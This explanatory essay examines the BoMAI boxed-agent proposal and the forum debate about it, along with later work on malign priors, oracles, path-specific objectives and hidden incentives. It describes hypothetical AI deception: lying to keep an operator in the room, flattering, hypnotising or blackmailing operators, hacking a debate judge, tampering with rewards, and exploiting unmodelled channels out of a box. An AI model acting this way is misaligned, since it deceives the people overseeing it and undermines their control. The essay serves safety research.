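Cohen and colleagues offer only what they call hand-waving about BoMAI's early learning. They expect it to learn quickly, especially from the mentor's episodes, that it gets no more reward after the door opens, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That order of learning is plausible. But learning that reward stops when the door opens doesn't help rule out the memory model, which also predicts zeros after that point unless somebody alters them.

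### Ten simulated environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model. They used the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public list of programs that learn to control simulated systems such as a pendulum or a walking robot, as it stood on 3 September 2019. They considered programs that performed above the median and used a neural network. The width of a network's largest hidden layer served as a measure of its memory, and they kept the program with the smallest value for each environment. The number of variables in the environment's state served as a measure of its size, so they excluded environments in which the program sees raw pixels. Ten environments remained:

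| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The two columns rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But width varies a lot between environments with the same state dimension, by a factor of four for the two bipedal walkers. A programmer may pick a width out of habit, and a network that works may not be the smallest one that would. The networks also had to choose good actions, which doesn't always require a full model of the environment.

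More importantly, the comparison is between unrelated environments, while the Space Requirements Assumption is about two models of the same room, one of which also covers what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues concede this. They call the data preliminary, say it doesn't settle the matter, and propose comparing an environment with another whose state includes everything in the first and more. They hadn't found any such data.

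Even that experiment would show only what is typical. The assumption covers every accurate non-benign model, so a single unusually compact one would refute it, and training networks is unlikely to find the most compact model possible. The Gym data are therefore very weak evidence, and the assumption still rests on the intuition about extra memory.

### The earlier penalty on time

The forum debate took place in 2019, when $\beta^\ell$ in BoMAI's prior penalised a model for the number of computation steps it needed per episode instead of its memory use. To make the memory model slower than the operator model, the setup needed an antechamber, which the operator entered before leaving the room. There, with a fixed probability $p$, the operator had to take a drug that caused amnesia.

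The drug was a trap for the memory model, which has to simulate the operator's life after the episode before it knows whether the operator will remember the episode. When it guesses wrong, some of its computation is wasted. Suppose a wrong guess wastes $c_1$ steps if the operator does forget and $c_2$ steps if not. However the model guesses, its average waste per episode is at least

$$\min\{c_1\,p,\; c_2\,(1-p)\}$$

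With $p = 0.5$ and 100 wasted steps either way, that is 50 steps per episode. Cohen and colleagues assumed that such waste is unavoidable, and called this the Useless Computation Assumption. They needed two more assumptions, including "No Grue", which penalised models for behaving differently at different times. In a February 2020 note on the forum post, Cohen wrote that the new prior was "totally different, and much better". It made the antechamber and the Useless Computation and No Grue assumptions unnecessary.

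Cohen gave Christiano a $90 prize for finding a serious flaw in the first form of the time penalty. That form measured a model's complexity by the shortest program that could print its description, and it ignored how long the printing took. Christiano supposed that an exact simulation of physics needs at least $10^{15}$ steps per episode. Even at $\beta = 0.999$, the penalty would divide the simulation's weight by about $e^{10^{12}}$. A rival model could be a lookup table with the right prediction for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first $N$ episodes. A short program could print the table, so it would count as simple, and looking up an answer is fast. By his estimate, the simulation would overtake such tables only when $N$ exceeded the busy beaver number for $10^{12}$, which is far larger than any number in physics. The limit theorem would still hold, but the time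 penalty would have no effect for any realistic number of episodes.

Cohen said he hadn't noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. In response, he based the prior on a machine's number of states, so that a huge table carries a huge penalty. The later penalty on memory also removes the problem, because saving time no longer gives a model any advantage, and a table covering every possible action sequence would take up an enormous amount of the bounded tape.

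### Agents hidden in simple hypotheses

Dai won the largest prize, $120, for objecting that a huge collection of programs also contains some very short ones that simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life could evolve. The inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere is using part of their universe as a source of predictions. They would then have a reason to predict accurately for a long time, so that their program gained weight, and then to output something that served their own goals at a crucial moment. This could let them manipulate BoMAI's choice of actions and, through the operator, our world.

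Dai's starting point was that known methods for simulating quantum physics exactly on an ordinary computer take exponential time. With a penalty on computation time, the true model would therefore rank far below clever approximations for a long time, and intelligent beings are good at inventing such approximations.

Cohen answered that the beings' program could not win, because a program that just runs their prediction algorithm, whatever it is, would be faster than one that first simulates the beings. Dai replied that the program with the beings might still be much shorter. To explain why, Christiano supposed that the laws of physics take $n$ bits to write down and a good fast approximation takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is far larger than $n$. A program that lists the approximation directly needs $N$ bits, while one that contains a scientist who learns the laws and derives the approximation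 may need only about $n$.

Cohen granted that programs that reason this way could do well, but argued that "do science" is shorter than "do science and later betray whoever relies on you". He was 97% confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world makes it at least twice as slow, and 75% confident that simulating evolved life is egregiously slow. Dai and Christiano thought that an agent written directly into the program, with its most heavily used routines built in, would avoid most of that slowdown. They didn't reach agreement. Cohen had put the chance that such agents would dominate the first form of the prior at about one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes.

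BoMAI plans with a single model, which makes such an attack harder. A hidden agent needs the highest weight of any hypothesis and can't combine its weight with others. Cohen pointed out that in a system that averages over its hypotheses, many hidden agents with a combined weight of perhaps 1/50 might be enough to do damage.

Dai also doubted that the designers could find a safe value of $\beta$ by experiment. If $\beta$ is tiny, the leading model outputs random bits, which is harmless but useless. As $\beta$ rises, BoMAI becomes more capable and perhaps, at some unknown point, dangerous. Cohen advised starting with a small $\beta$ and raising it. But Dai noticed that the penalty applies only once, while the advantage of a more accurate model accumulates with every episode. If one model starts $2^{1000}$ times behind another but gives each episode's events a 1% higher probability, it takes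 the lead after about 70,000 episodes. BoMAI therefore moves to more demanding models over time at any value of $\beta$.

Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh simplicity, not accuracy, so that a malign model starts out ranked below a benign one that predicts equally well. He also suggested that once BoMAI had enough data for human-level performance, the designers could exclude world-models that use fewer than a minimum number of computation steps per episode, and raise that minimum every episode until BoMAI reached human level. He assumed, without proof, that malign models always take longer than the corresponding benign ones by some constant factor. If so, he expected a gradual increase to be safe.

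### Which objections survive the penalty on memory

Dai's point about quantum physics largely no longer applies, because the revised prior doesn't penalise computation time. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system in a modest amount of memory if it is allowed to run for exponentially long. A model of the true environment therefore competes much better with other world-models than it did in 2019.

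The hidden agents remain possible, and the revision helps them in one way, because it does not penalise memory used between episodes. A short program could simulate a civilisation on the unbounded tape, let it find the most compact way to predict the next episode, and copy only the result onto the bounded tape. The penalty would then apply to that compact predictor but not to the civilisation that designed it.

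If the civilisation plans to deviate from accurate predictions one day, its program isn't $\varepsilon$-accurate, so the Space Requirements Assumption doesn't apply to it. The theorem still implies that BoMAI eventually stops using such programs, but only after they deviate or a better model overtakes them. Christiano and Dai were worried about the finite period before that happens.

A different commenter in the forum discussion described a hidden agent that never needs to deviate detectably. Its program predicts the correct reward for any action the mentor might take. From the other actions, the agent picks the one it wants BoMAI to take, provided that it is at least as good as the mentor's best, and the program predicts that reward correctly too. It predicts zero for the rest. BoMAI takes the chosen action, gets the reward it expected, and never tries the others, so the program could stay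 in first place forever.

Cohen argued that his assumption covers this case. A program that picks actions for their effects on the outside world has to model those effects, which takes extra computation, and a program that doesn't is benign. The commenter had anticipated this and pointed out that the program also saves computation by dismissing most actions without working out their consequences. Cohen answered that only computation along the path BoMAI actually takes counts. Under the new prior the issue is memory, and the bounded tape has to be long enough for $\mu$ to predict the result of every possible action. A program that dismisses the demanding actions might need fewer cells. The Space Requirements Assumption is that these savings are always smaller than the extra memory needed to model the outside world, but the Gym data provide no evidence for or against this.

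David Krueger won a smaller prize for a related doubt. He argued that an accurate model must simulate the operator's thoughts to predict the operator, and that these thoughts include guesses about what will happen after the episode. A non-benign model could reuse those guesses. Cohen replied that no operator imagines every relevant event, so the reuse would be imperfect and the model would still need some extra computation. That seems right if the model simulates the whole outside world, but less certain if its simulation is crude.

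### Later work on malign priors

Most of the later debate concerns the Solomonoff prior, an ideal weighting of all computer programs in which shorter ones get more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) is a widely read version of the argument that many programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior's predictions and will be able to do so effectively. Xu used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules produce very complex patterns, to illustrate how little it takes to specify a rich universe.

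In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned one step of the argument. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, which makes it unclear how they could search for universes where somebody relies on it. For the argument to work, understanding the prior well enough to exploit it would have to take much less computing power than using it. Someone replied on the same page that such gaps are extremely common, because algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ greatly in efficiency, and that a malign hypothesis only needs a more efficient algorithm than the system considering it.

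Wyeth objected to the word "attack". If sound reasoning gives real weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose makers might interfere, then we should take this possibility seriously too, and a prior that does so isn't making a mistake. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) reports that its author has since moved some way towards Christiano's view. Others accept the argument but not the alarm. LessWrong's list of malign prior arguments includes a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner under the title *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

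A prior that limits resources, as BoMAI's does, might behave differently from Solomonoff's. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano called it an interesting open question whether a severe enough penalty on circuit size, the number of basic operations wired into a computation, would avoid every problem of this form. Cohen and colleagues note that their measure of space is closely related to circuit size, but the relation covers only the episode phase. Extending the penalty to the time between episodes would penalise models that contain hidden civilisations, but it would also penalise the true model, which tracks the rest of the world during that time.

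## Could the agent cause harm outside without any reason to?

If the safety proof applies in full and BoMAI plans with a benign world-model, the agent has no reason to affect the outside world in any particular way. But it has no reason to avoid affecting the outside world either, and people will leave the room and act on what it has told them.

### Indifference is not aversion

Suppose BoMAI can offer the cancer researcher one of three proposals. The table gives the harm outside the box in arbitrary units and compares BoMAI with an averse agent that loses 0.01 utility for each unit of harm.

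| Proposal | BoMAI's reward | Harm outside | Averse agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on cell cultures | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Engineered virus that may escape the laboratory | 8 | 1,000 | −2 |
| The same virus, described more impressively | 8.01 | 1,000 | −1.99 |

If BoMAI can choose only between the cell cultures and the plainly described virus, it could pick either. Exact ties in reward are probably rare, but once the more impressive description is available, BoMAI will choose it. Harm outside doesn't reduce BoMAI's reward, so it would cause any amount of harm for even the smallest gain in reward.

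Making the agent averse to harm would undo the design, because the agent could then have a reason to get out and stop other people from doing harm. The penalty for wetting the fence likewise gave Mr Jones an incentive to control it. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a content recommender, which may try to stop a user from developing new interests if it is penalised for changing the user's preferences. The paper distinguishes impact measures, which "try not to influence", from removing the incentive, so that the agent doesn't try to influence.

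Whether an agent's indifference is enough to prevent harm depends on what the agent might disturb. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm there, and stable if side effects are unlikely to. A puzzle box is both, because pressing the right spots opens it but fumbling doesn't. Removing an agent's incentive protects whatever is stable. One example can show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem.

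The case for BoMAI therefore depends on the outside world being fairly stable against what a satisfied operator might do. In the discussion below *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen offered a default assumption to this effect, that surprising things happen only under optimisation pressure. He presented it as a starting point, to hold until someone looks at a particular case more closely.

### What BoMAI wants from the operator

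The operator's state of mind is different, because it lies on the causal path from BoMAI's answer to its reward. The same path exists wherever human approval supplies the reward, including in the training of language models. BoMAI gains as much from flattering or deceiving the operator as from informing them, if doing so raises the reward by the same amount.

BoMAI also gains by keeping the door shut. In Dai's emergency-treatment example, a truthful yes might earn a reward of 1 and then nothing for the remaining nine steps, because the operator rushes out. A false no, followed by nine more steps of agreeable conversation at 0.8 each, earns about 8. Cohen accepted that this limits the tasks BoMAI can do. The operator has to be able to reward success without leaving the room, so "give an answer that sounds plausible" qualifies as a task, but "give the true answer to a difficult question" does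 not. Dai's remedy of a single total reward would remove the reason for delay, but BoMAI would still give whichever answer the operator rewarded most, which may be reassurance if the operator is frightened.

A sufficiently capable agent might do much more than tell white lies. Another commenter in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion predicted that BoMAI would hack the operator's mind whenever it expected a reward below 1, and so would never solve a problem harder than hacking the operator. Dai gave a probability above 0.9 that hypnosis or something like it would be the best strategy, if the episode had enough exchanges and allowed long enough answers.

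Cohen expected hacking a person to be harder than most tasks, and proposed making it harder still by having a second operator, in a separate half of the room, watch the first for signs of hypnosis. The second operator's only power would be to end the episode. This should deter crude manipulation. But BoMAI's actions could also influence the second operator's judgement, and through it BoMAI's reward, so BoMAI would have a reason to deceive them too.

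The commenter thought that making the operator harder to hack might even be dangerous. On this view, an agent that can get full reward by manipulating one person won't bother with anything more difficult, but if designers close off that route, the agent may find it easier to attack the box. Cohen repeated that the design depends on a secure box, and he agreed that the commenter would be right if the box were not secure. Both positions make sense given their assumptions about the box, and the disagreement is about whether anyone can build one that is secure enough.

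### Would a persuaded operator do harm outside?

Dai's main worry was that the operator might go home and spread ideas picked up from BoMAI. BoMAI might talk the operator into a view of the world on which BoMAI deserves maximum reward, or give a series of answers that feel extremely insightful.

Cohen found it plausible that BoMAI would make operators devoted to it in some sense. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world or cause an extinction, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach them how. Dai answered that he was thinking instead of bad but very persuasive ideas that permanently limit what humanity can achieve. He thought a good future might depend on solving certain moral and philosophical problems correctly, and that such ideas could prevent this.

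Cohen and Dai agreed that a superintelligence that set out to corrupt humanity's values in this way would probably succeed, but they disagreed about how likely an agent was to corrupt them by accident while trying only to please one person in a closed room. Cohen looked for historical precedents and doubted that even Christianity was virulent enough, or far enough from any satisfactory set of values, to count as one. He compared the situation to the first nuclear explosion. People were right to ask whether its unprecedented heat would ignite the atmosphere, and he thought it was also right to ask about the consequences of the unprecedented states of mind that a very intelligent agent might cause. Dai thought his own concern was more specific. Cohen gave him a $40 prize for "a plausible dangerous side-effect".

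Dai's argument seems stronger than Cohen's on one point. Cohen's default assumption suits side effects unrelated to reward, but this one is closely connected to it. An idea that makes an operator generous has to be convincing, and convincing ideas tend to spread. BoMAI's search for the most rewarding answer therefore also favours answers that spread, although BoMAI places no value on their spreading. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with the general observation that an agent may systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to control, if that variable is statistically related to its utility. Carey's impact incentives, defined earlier, cover the same kind of effect. But this doesn't show how bad the effect would be, and Cohen's remark that most devotees have limited power still gives some reason to think the harm would be limited.

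They also disagreed about learning from mistakes. Cohen argued that a hypnotised operator is not a catastrophe, so the designers could change the setup and try again. Dai replied that the designers are more likely to meet a catastrophic form of manipulation if they keep blocking each form as they find it than if they give up on the design after the first. If one form in ten is catastrophic and each repair leads BoMAI to a new form at random, the risk is 10% for one attempt but about 65% over ten. Cohen wasn't persuaded, and they left the question open.

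### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues treat blackmail as a more serious concern than ordinary deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. If it set up such a threat, it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside.

They give two reasons for thinking this isn't extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who would have to carry out the threat, knowingly or not. An operator who received a threat could therefore defeat it by doing nothing after leaving, which makes it hard for BoMAI to threaten credibly. Second, even if some threat would work, an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one.

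The argument about doing nothing works well when BoMAI openly threatens an operator who stays calm. It is weaker if BoMAI has already persuaded the operator of something and only then reveals what it was for. Doing nothing also defeats the purpose of the episode, which was to send someone out with a proposal to try. A cautious owner could accept that loss and discard everything from any episode that contained a threat.

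### Convincing answers and correct ones

Even an honest and sensible operator can reward only what they can recognise. Christiano objected that BoMAI therefore gives answers that look good rather than answers that are good. He added that if he used such a system in a complicated world full of people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions, he would expect to be left behind quickly. Another commenter concluded that a system's owners would have a strong incentive to switch the safety measures off. Cohen replied that owners would keep the measures if they believed these were preventing human extinction, and that BoMAI adds no new pressure to build something dangerous. That may be so, but an owner who doubts the danger still has good reason to prefer a more useful system.

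Cohen and colleagues answer the objection about usefulness by arguing that people can experiment until the answers improve, as they do with existing systems, because deception by an unambitious agent isn't dangerous. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, a team that now understands the problem better goes in to hear a new one. In the next episode, they ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. Whether or not they reject it, they can better judge the proposal after that.

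Dai pointed out that the argument against a proposal is also optimised to sound good. The team would need another episode to hear the reply, then another for the reply to that, and so on. If every claim had ten possible replies and the arguments ran five replies deep, there would be 100,000 lines of argument to examine. Cohen conceded that the search grows exponentially. He hoped operators would learn to dismiss bad reasoning noticeably more often than good, until reasoning correctly was BoMAI's easiest way to seem convincing. Dai thought the operators might just as easily face an endless supply of new tricks, and saw no way to tell which would happen without a superintelligent AI to test.

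### Debate inside the box

AI debate would let the machines do this searching. The theory is that convincing but false arguments are harder to find when an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in them.

Sealing the debate in a room like BoMAI's stops the arguments from affecting the verdict through the outside world. They can still affect it through the judge's mind, and the design relies on the opponent to keep that influence in check. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion about other schemes in which a helper system advises a human overseer. The agent being overseen still has an incentive to deceive the human, and now has one to deceive the helper too. They also worry that the two systems might collude. But debaters have nothing to gain from colluding as long as one's win is the other's loss and neither cares about anything else. The sealed debate is less useful, though, because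 the question must have a yes-or-no answer and the judge still has to decide without leaving to test anything.

The main objection is that a debater might attack the judge's mind directly. Dai imagined a debater who is about to lose and warns the judge that reading any more of the opponent's text will let the opponent take over the judge's mind. The judge must stop reading if the warning is true, but stopping lets a liar win if it is false. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading and give the debater who issued the warning a 25% chance of winning. Dai noticed that this would make hacking the judge a good strategy, since a debater who was caught would still win 75% of the time.

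Cohen fell back on the assumption that exposing an attempt to mystify the judge is easier than carrying one out. Dai compared the judge to a computer with a flaw that lets an incoming message seize control, so a warning in words would not help if the judge kept reading while the attack arrived. Neither knew how to verify the assumption without putting a person in the room, and Cohen said he had little to add.

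### Rewarding better predictions

Cohen and colleagues also propose an "enlightening" BoMAI, which is rewarded for the accuracy of the operator's predictions instead of for the operator's approval. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of some event and enters a credence $c$, the probability they assign to it. A log records whether such events eventually happen. The agent's score for the episode is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't.

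If the agent predicts from the log that an event has an 80% chance, its expected scores, with natural logarithms, are:

| Operator's credence | Agent's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 |

The agent does best when the operator shares its beliefs, and does worse if it makes the operator overconfident. It predicts the log as a fixed sequence that its actions can't alter. Its predictions therefore leave out any effect its actions could have on events through the outside world, so it sees no reason to rig those events.

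The agent can still affect the world through the operator's beliefs, and the design relies on this. The hope is that telling the truth is now the best way for the agent to influence those beliefs, but the operator can hold a good credence without understanding the subject. Cohen had noticed this problem in his earlier attempt at an oracle. He expected that an oracle asked about possible drugs would tell the operator to predict failure every time, because most drugs fail. It might also ignore a question about curing cancer because the operator had larger gaps in their knowledge of economics. He thought that a better scoring rule and prediction tasks related to the question would help, but warned that he hadn't thought about the approach for some time and had little confidence in the details. The variant also still needs the sealed room, because without it, Cohen and colleagues note, the agent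 would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at predicting.

### Answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle takes the reader out of the rewarded path altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, ask it to predict a number $F$, such as a company's profit. They call the case in which a machine scores the answer $o$ and nobody reads it an "erasure", $E$, and they make it rare. The reward can be

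$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody has read the prediction.

One test of the idea used a small neural network as the oracle and 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the oracle's prediction, a company made its natural profit. If people read it, the profit became 70% of the natural figure plus 60% of the prediction. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Once trained, it should therefore predict 6 for a company with a natural profit of 6, and the company makes 7.8 after people read this. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would predict 10.5, the only figure that would come true once published. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

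That is a drawback if the user wants to know what will actually happen, but less of one for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want self-defeating prophecies, and for that we need a forecast of what would happen without the warning. The more serious limitation is that a machine has to score the answers. The oracle can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. The counterfactual oracle therefore can't do the tasks for which BoMAI needs a human operator. It also learns only from erasures, so at an erasure rate of 1% it gets feedback on one question in a hundred. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the oracle's planning model.

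The oracle is as indifferent as BoMAI to what readers do. If it reports a 5% chance that a bank will fail and the report starts a run on the bank, its reward doesn't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, a low-bandwidth oracle, limits this kind of accident by choosing only from a short list of answers that people have checked in advance. People could inspect each of the 32 possible 5-bit answers. Two oracles that each supplied half of a 10-bit answer could produce 1,024 combinations, and they might cooperate on a dangerous one if neither got its reward before the other answered. Dai similarly suggested limiting the number and length of BoMAI's messages. Short answers reduce the harm an indifferent agent can do, but they rule out research proposals.

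### Ignoring one path to the reward

A path-specific objective tells an agent to count only the effects that reach its reward by approved routes. Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part, $\mathbf{Z}$, which is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. A user's political beliefs might be an example. To evaluate an action $a$, the agent calculates

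$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is its utility if it takes $a$ and later follows the policy $\pi$, while the delicate part develops as it would have done after some default action $\bar a$. This cuts every path from the action through $\mathbf{Z}$ to utility.

In their first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates as though they will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore sees no gain in pushing them and takes the long path. But a random fault sometimes changes the agent's action, and if this makes it push the person in by accident, it then takes the short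 path. It would also have no reason to help them out of the water.

The second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully harming the accuracy of the recommendations. But removing the incentive to change users' preferences didn't stop the drift, because those preferences were not stable in this simulation. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because an accurate system shows people the same topics again and again.

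Farquhar and colleagues present this as the main limitation of their method. Designers also need a causal model of the system and must decide which parts are delicate, which is partly an ethical question. Except for effects within a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the quantities the agent needs, so designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions.

BoMAI presents an extra difficulty because its reward is the operator's opinion. If the designers treated all of the operator's beliefs as delicate, they would cut the only path from the answer to the reward, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one answer over another. They could instead reward the agent according to a model of how the operator would have judged the answer before the conversation began. That removes the gain from flattery, but also from explaining something true that the operator didn't know.

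### Ignoring influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* builds a similar restriction into how an agent makes decisions. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". Before it chooses, an LCDT agent cuts the last link in every path in its causal model from its own decision to a decision by any other agent, including its future self. It then assumes that these agents will act according to fixed probabilities, whatever it does. A commenter on the post compared this with the counterfactual oracle, which instead breaks the first link in the chain from an answer to human decisions.

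Such an agent doesn't expect anything it tells people to change their behavior, so it has no reason to deceive them. As *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges, it can't even ask a human to open a door for it. In BoMAI's room, it would also have no reason to write a good proposal, since it would expect the same reward from random text. The post therefore suggests using LCDT agents for imitation. An agent could be rewarded for matching the answer of a person who can consult many simulated copies of themselves, which wouldn't require influencing the person.

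The restriction depends on labelling agents correctly. If the model represents a human as a mass of interacting parts, none of which counts as an agent, the guarantee disappears. Even correct labels leave loopholes. One commenter imagined someone about to press one of two buttons. The LCDT agent believes it can't change which button they press, but it can still swap what the buttons do.

The same commenter asked what such an agent would expect after burning a kite that someone was flying. It would be sure the kite no longer existed, yet think the person was probably still steering it left or right. Someone replied that this incoherence was acceptable because it appears only when the agent decides and would do no harm in an agent that merely imitates. The commenter then argued that an agent that can't foresee how its actions change what others can do might accept arbitrarily bad side effects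 on them for a marginal gain. It might even delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes its future self will keep producing the same output regardless.

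## What if the diagram leaves something out?

The lack of a path in the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive only if the diagram has an arrow for every causal link in the world. If its designers overlooked one, the proof no longer applies. An agent with accurate beliefs may then be more dangerous than a confused one, because it could discover the path they missed.

### Channels nobody drew

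While BoMAI's door is shut, no action may affect the outside world in a way that changes a reward in the same episode. Such an influence has to cross the wall twice, out and back, before the episode ends. A leak that only goes outward might let BoMAI do harm by accident, but it would give BoMAI no reason to do harm, since nothing outside could change its rewards in time. The builders still can't assume that a round trip requires two separate failures, because one gap may carry signals both ways. For example, the current in an ordinary power cable depends on what the computer is doing, and someone at the other end could respond by interrupting the supply.

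Cohen and colleagues describe their room as opaque to "all known ways that information can traverse space". This is an empirical claim that depends on what physicists know and on whether the builders follow the design, and a theorem about graphs can't establish either. Engineers can test the room by trying to send signals through its walls, but only through channels they think of, and a very capable agent may think of more.

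### One agent, many decisions

The soundness proof covers a single decision, but BoMAI chooses an action at every step. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. An analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, which is how the proof came to apply to BoMAI. This works for any single agent, but it doesn't show which action an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, the analyst can examine one decision at a time and assume that all the others follow fixed policies. This shows the incentives for each decision, but the assumption is often false, because an agent that gains information or control at one step may change its plans for the other steps.

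Carey uses a combination lock to show how much an incentive depends on the agent's other decisions. Suppose the combination is 9–9 and an agent sets one digit at each of two steps. If it sets the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because only another 9 opens the lock. If it sets the first digit to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next.

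An incentive at one step may therefore exist under every policy for the other steps, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or only under some policy that isn't optimal. Carey shows that a single test can exclude all these cases. The analyst replaces the other decisions with chance variables and looks for a path. BoMAI passes because no path leads from any of its actions, through the outside world, to a reward in the same episode. As long as the diagram is correct and there is only one agent, multiple decisions don't weaken the argument.

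Value of information is harder to analyse. Everitt and colleagues report a complete criterion for a single agent that makes several decisions, but it requires "sufficient recall", meaning roughly that the agent remembers enough to work out its decisions one after another. Carey extended part of the theory to agents without such memory but left the complete criterion open.

One obstacle is that a forgetful agent can use its choices to store information it won't remember. Suppose the agent sees a secret bit when it makes two early decisions, but remembers only those two choices when it makes a later one. It can make the choices equal when the bit is 0 and different when it is 1, then recover the bit later by comparing them. BoMAI remembers its whole history and doesn't need to do this, but a practical system with limited memory might.

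### Agents that respond to one another

With several agents, both ways of reducing the problem to one decision can fail. A single policy can't represent agents that want different things, and holding policies fixed ignores how the agents respond to one another. Everitt and colleagues note that extra information can lower an agent's utility, because a rival who knows the agent has it may behave more cautiously.

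Suppose Mr Jones can water only his neighbour's lawn, and the neighbour can water only Jones's. The diagram has no path from Jones's decision to his own grass. But if the neighbour knows Jones's rule, and waters only for people whose rule is to water in return, Jones gains by adopting that rule. Carey warns that when policies influence each other like this, agents may have incentives that a single-agent criterion would rule out.

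BoMAI's lifetime has a similar structure, because it maximises a different sum of rewards in each episode. A forum commenter proposed a trade between episodes that would work through policies in the same way. Cohen answered that BoMAI's planner considers only what its actions cause. This is a claim about how the planner works, which the diagram doesn't show.

### The actor and the critic

Sometimes designers may not realise that they are dealing with two agents. In actor-critic learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, a critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, analysed a version with a single step. The actor's action $A$ changes the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. If the critic gives the action a score of $Q(A)$,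 the two utilities are

$$U_{\text{actor}} = Q(A), \qquad U_{\text{critic}} = -(R - Q(A))^2$$

Suppose honest work leads to a reward of 0.8 and tampering leads to a reward of 1. A well-trained critic gives the actions these same scores, so the actor tampers. The test for an instrumental control incentive is whether the actor's utility would change if the state responded as though the actor had worked honestly. The real reward would fall to 0.8, but the actor's utility is the critic's score for tampering, which would still be 1. By the single-agent criterion, the actor therefore has no incentive to influence the state.

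The system nevertheless behaves exactly as if it had an instrumental control incentive. If the designers change the world so that tampering brings no reward, the critic learns to score tampering at 0 and the actor goes back to doing its task without tampering. In 2019 Paul Christiano raised a version of this problem with a diagram in which the critic was the only agent. That diagram also shows no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward.

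The incentive reappears in a coarser diagram, with one agent whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. Adding accurate details about how the system works can therefore hide an incentive. Carey gives a similar example with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action. The learner has an instrumental control incentive on the next state if all of it counts as the agent, but not if only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate counts, even though the machine is the same. Kenton and colleagues concluded that multi-agent systems need their own concept of an incentive, one that captures the combined influence of the actor and critic.

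### Training as an optimiser outside the graph

Designers may also build a myopic agent and then train or select it with a process that isn't myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this case in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it, no matter how long it trained.

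In their main test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, so Krueger and colleagues treated a learner as failing if it mostly cooperated. Ordinary learners that gave future rewards no weight almost always passed.

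They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each still updated itself only on its immediate reward.

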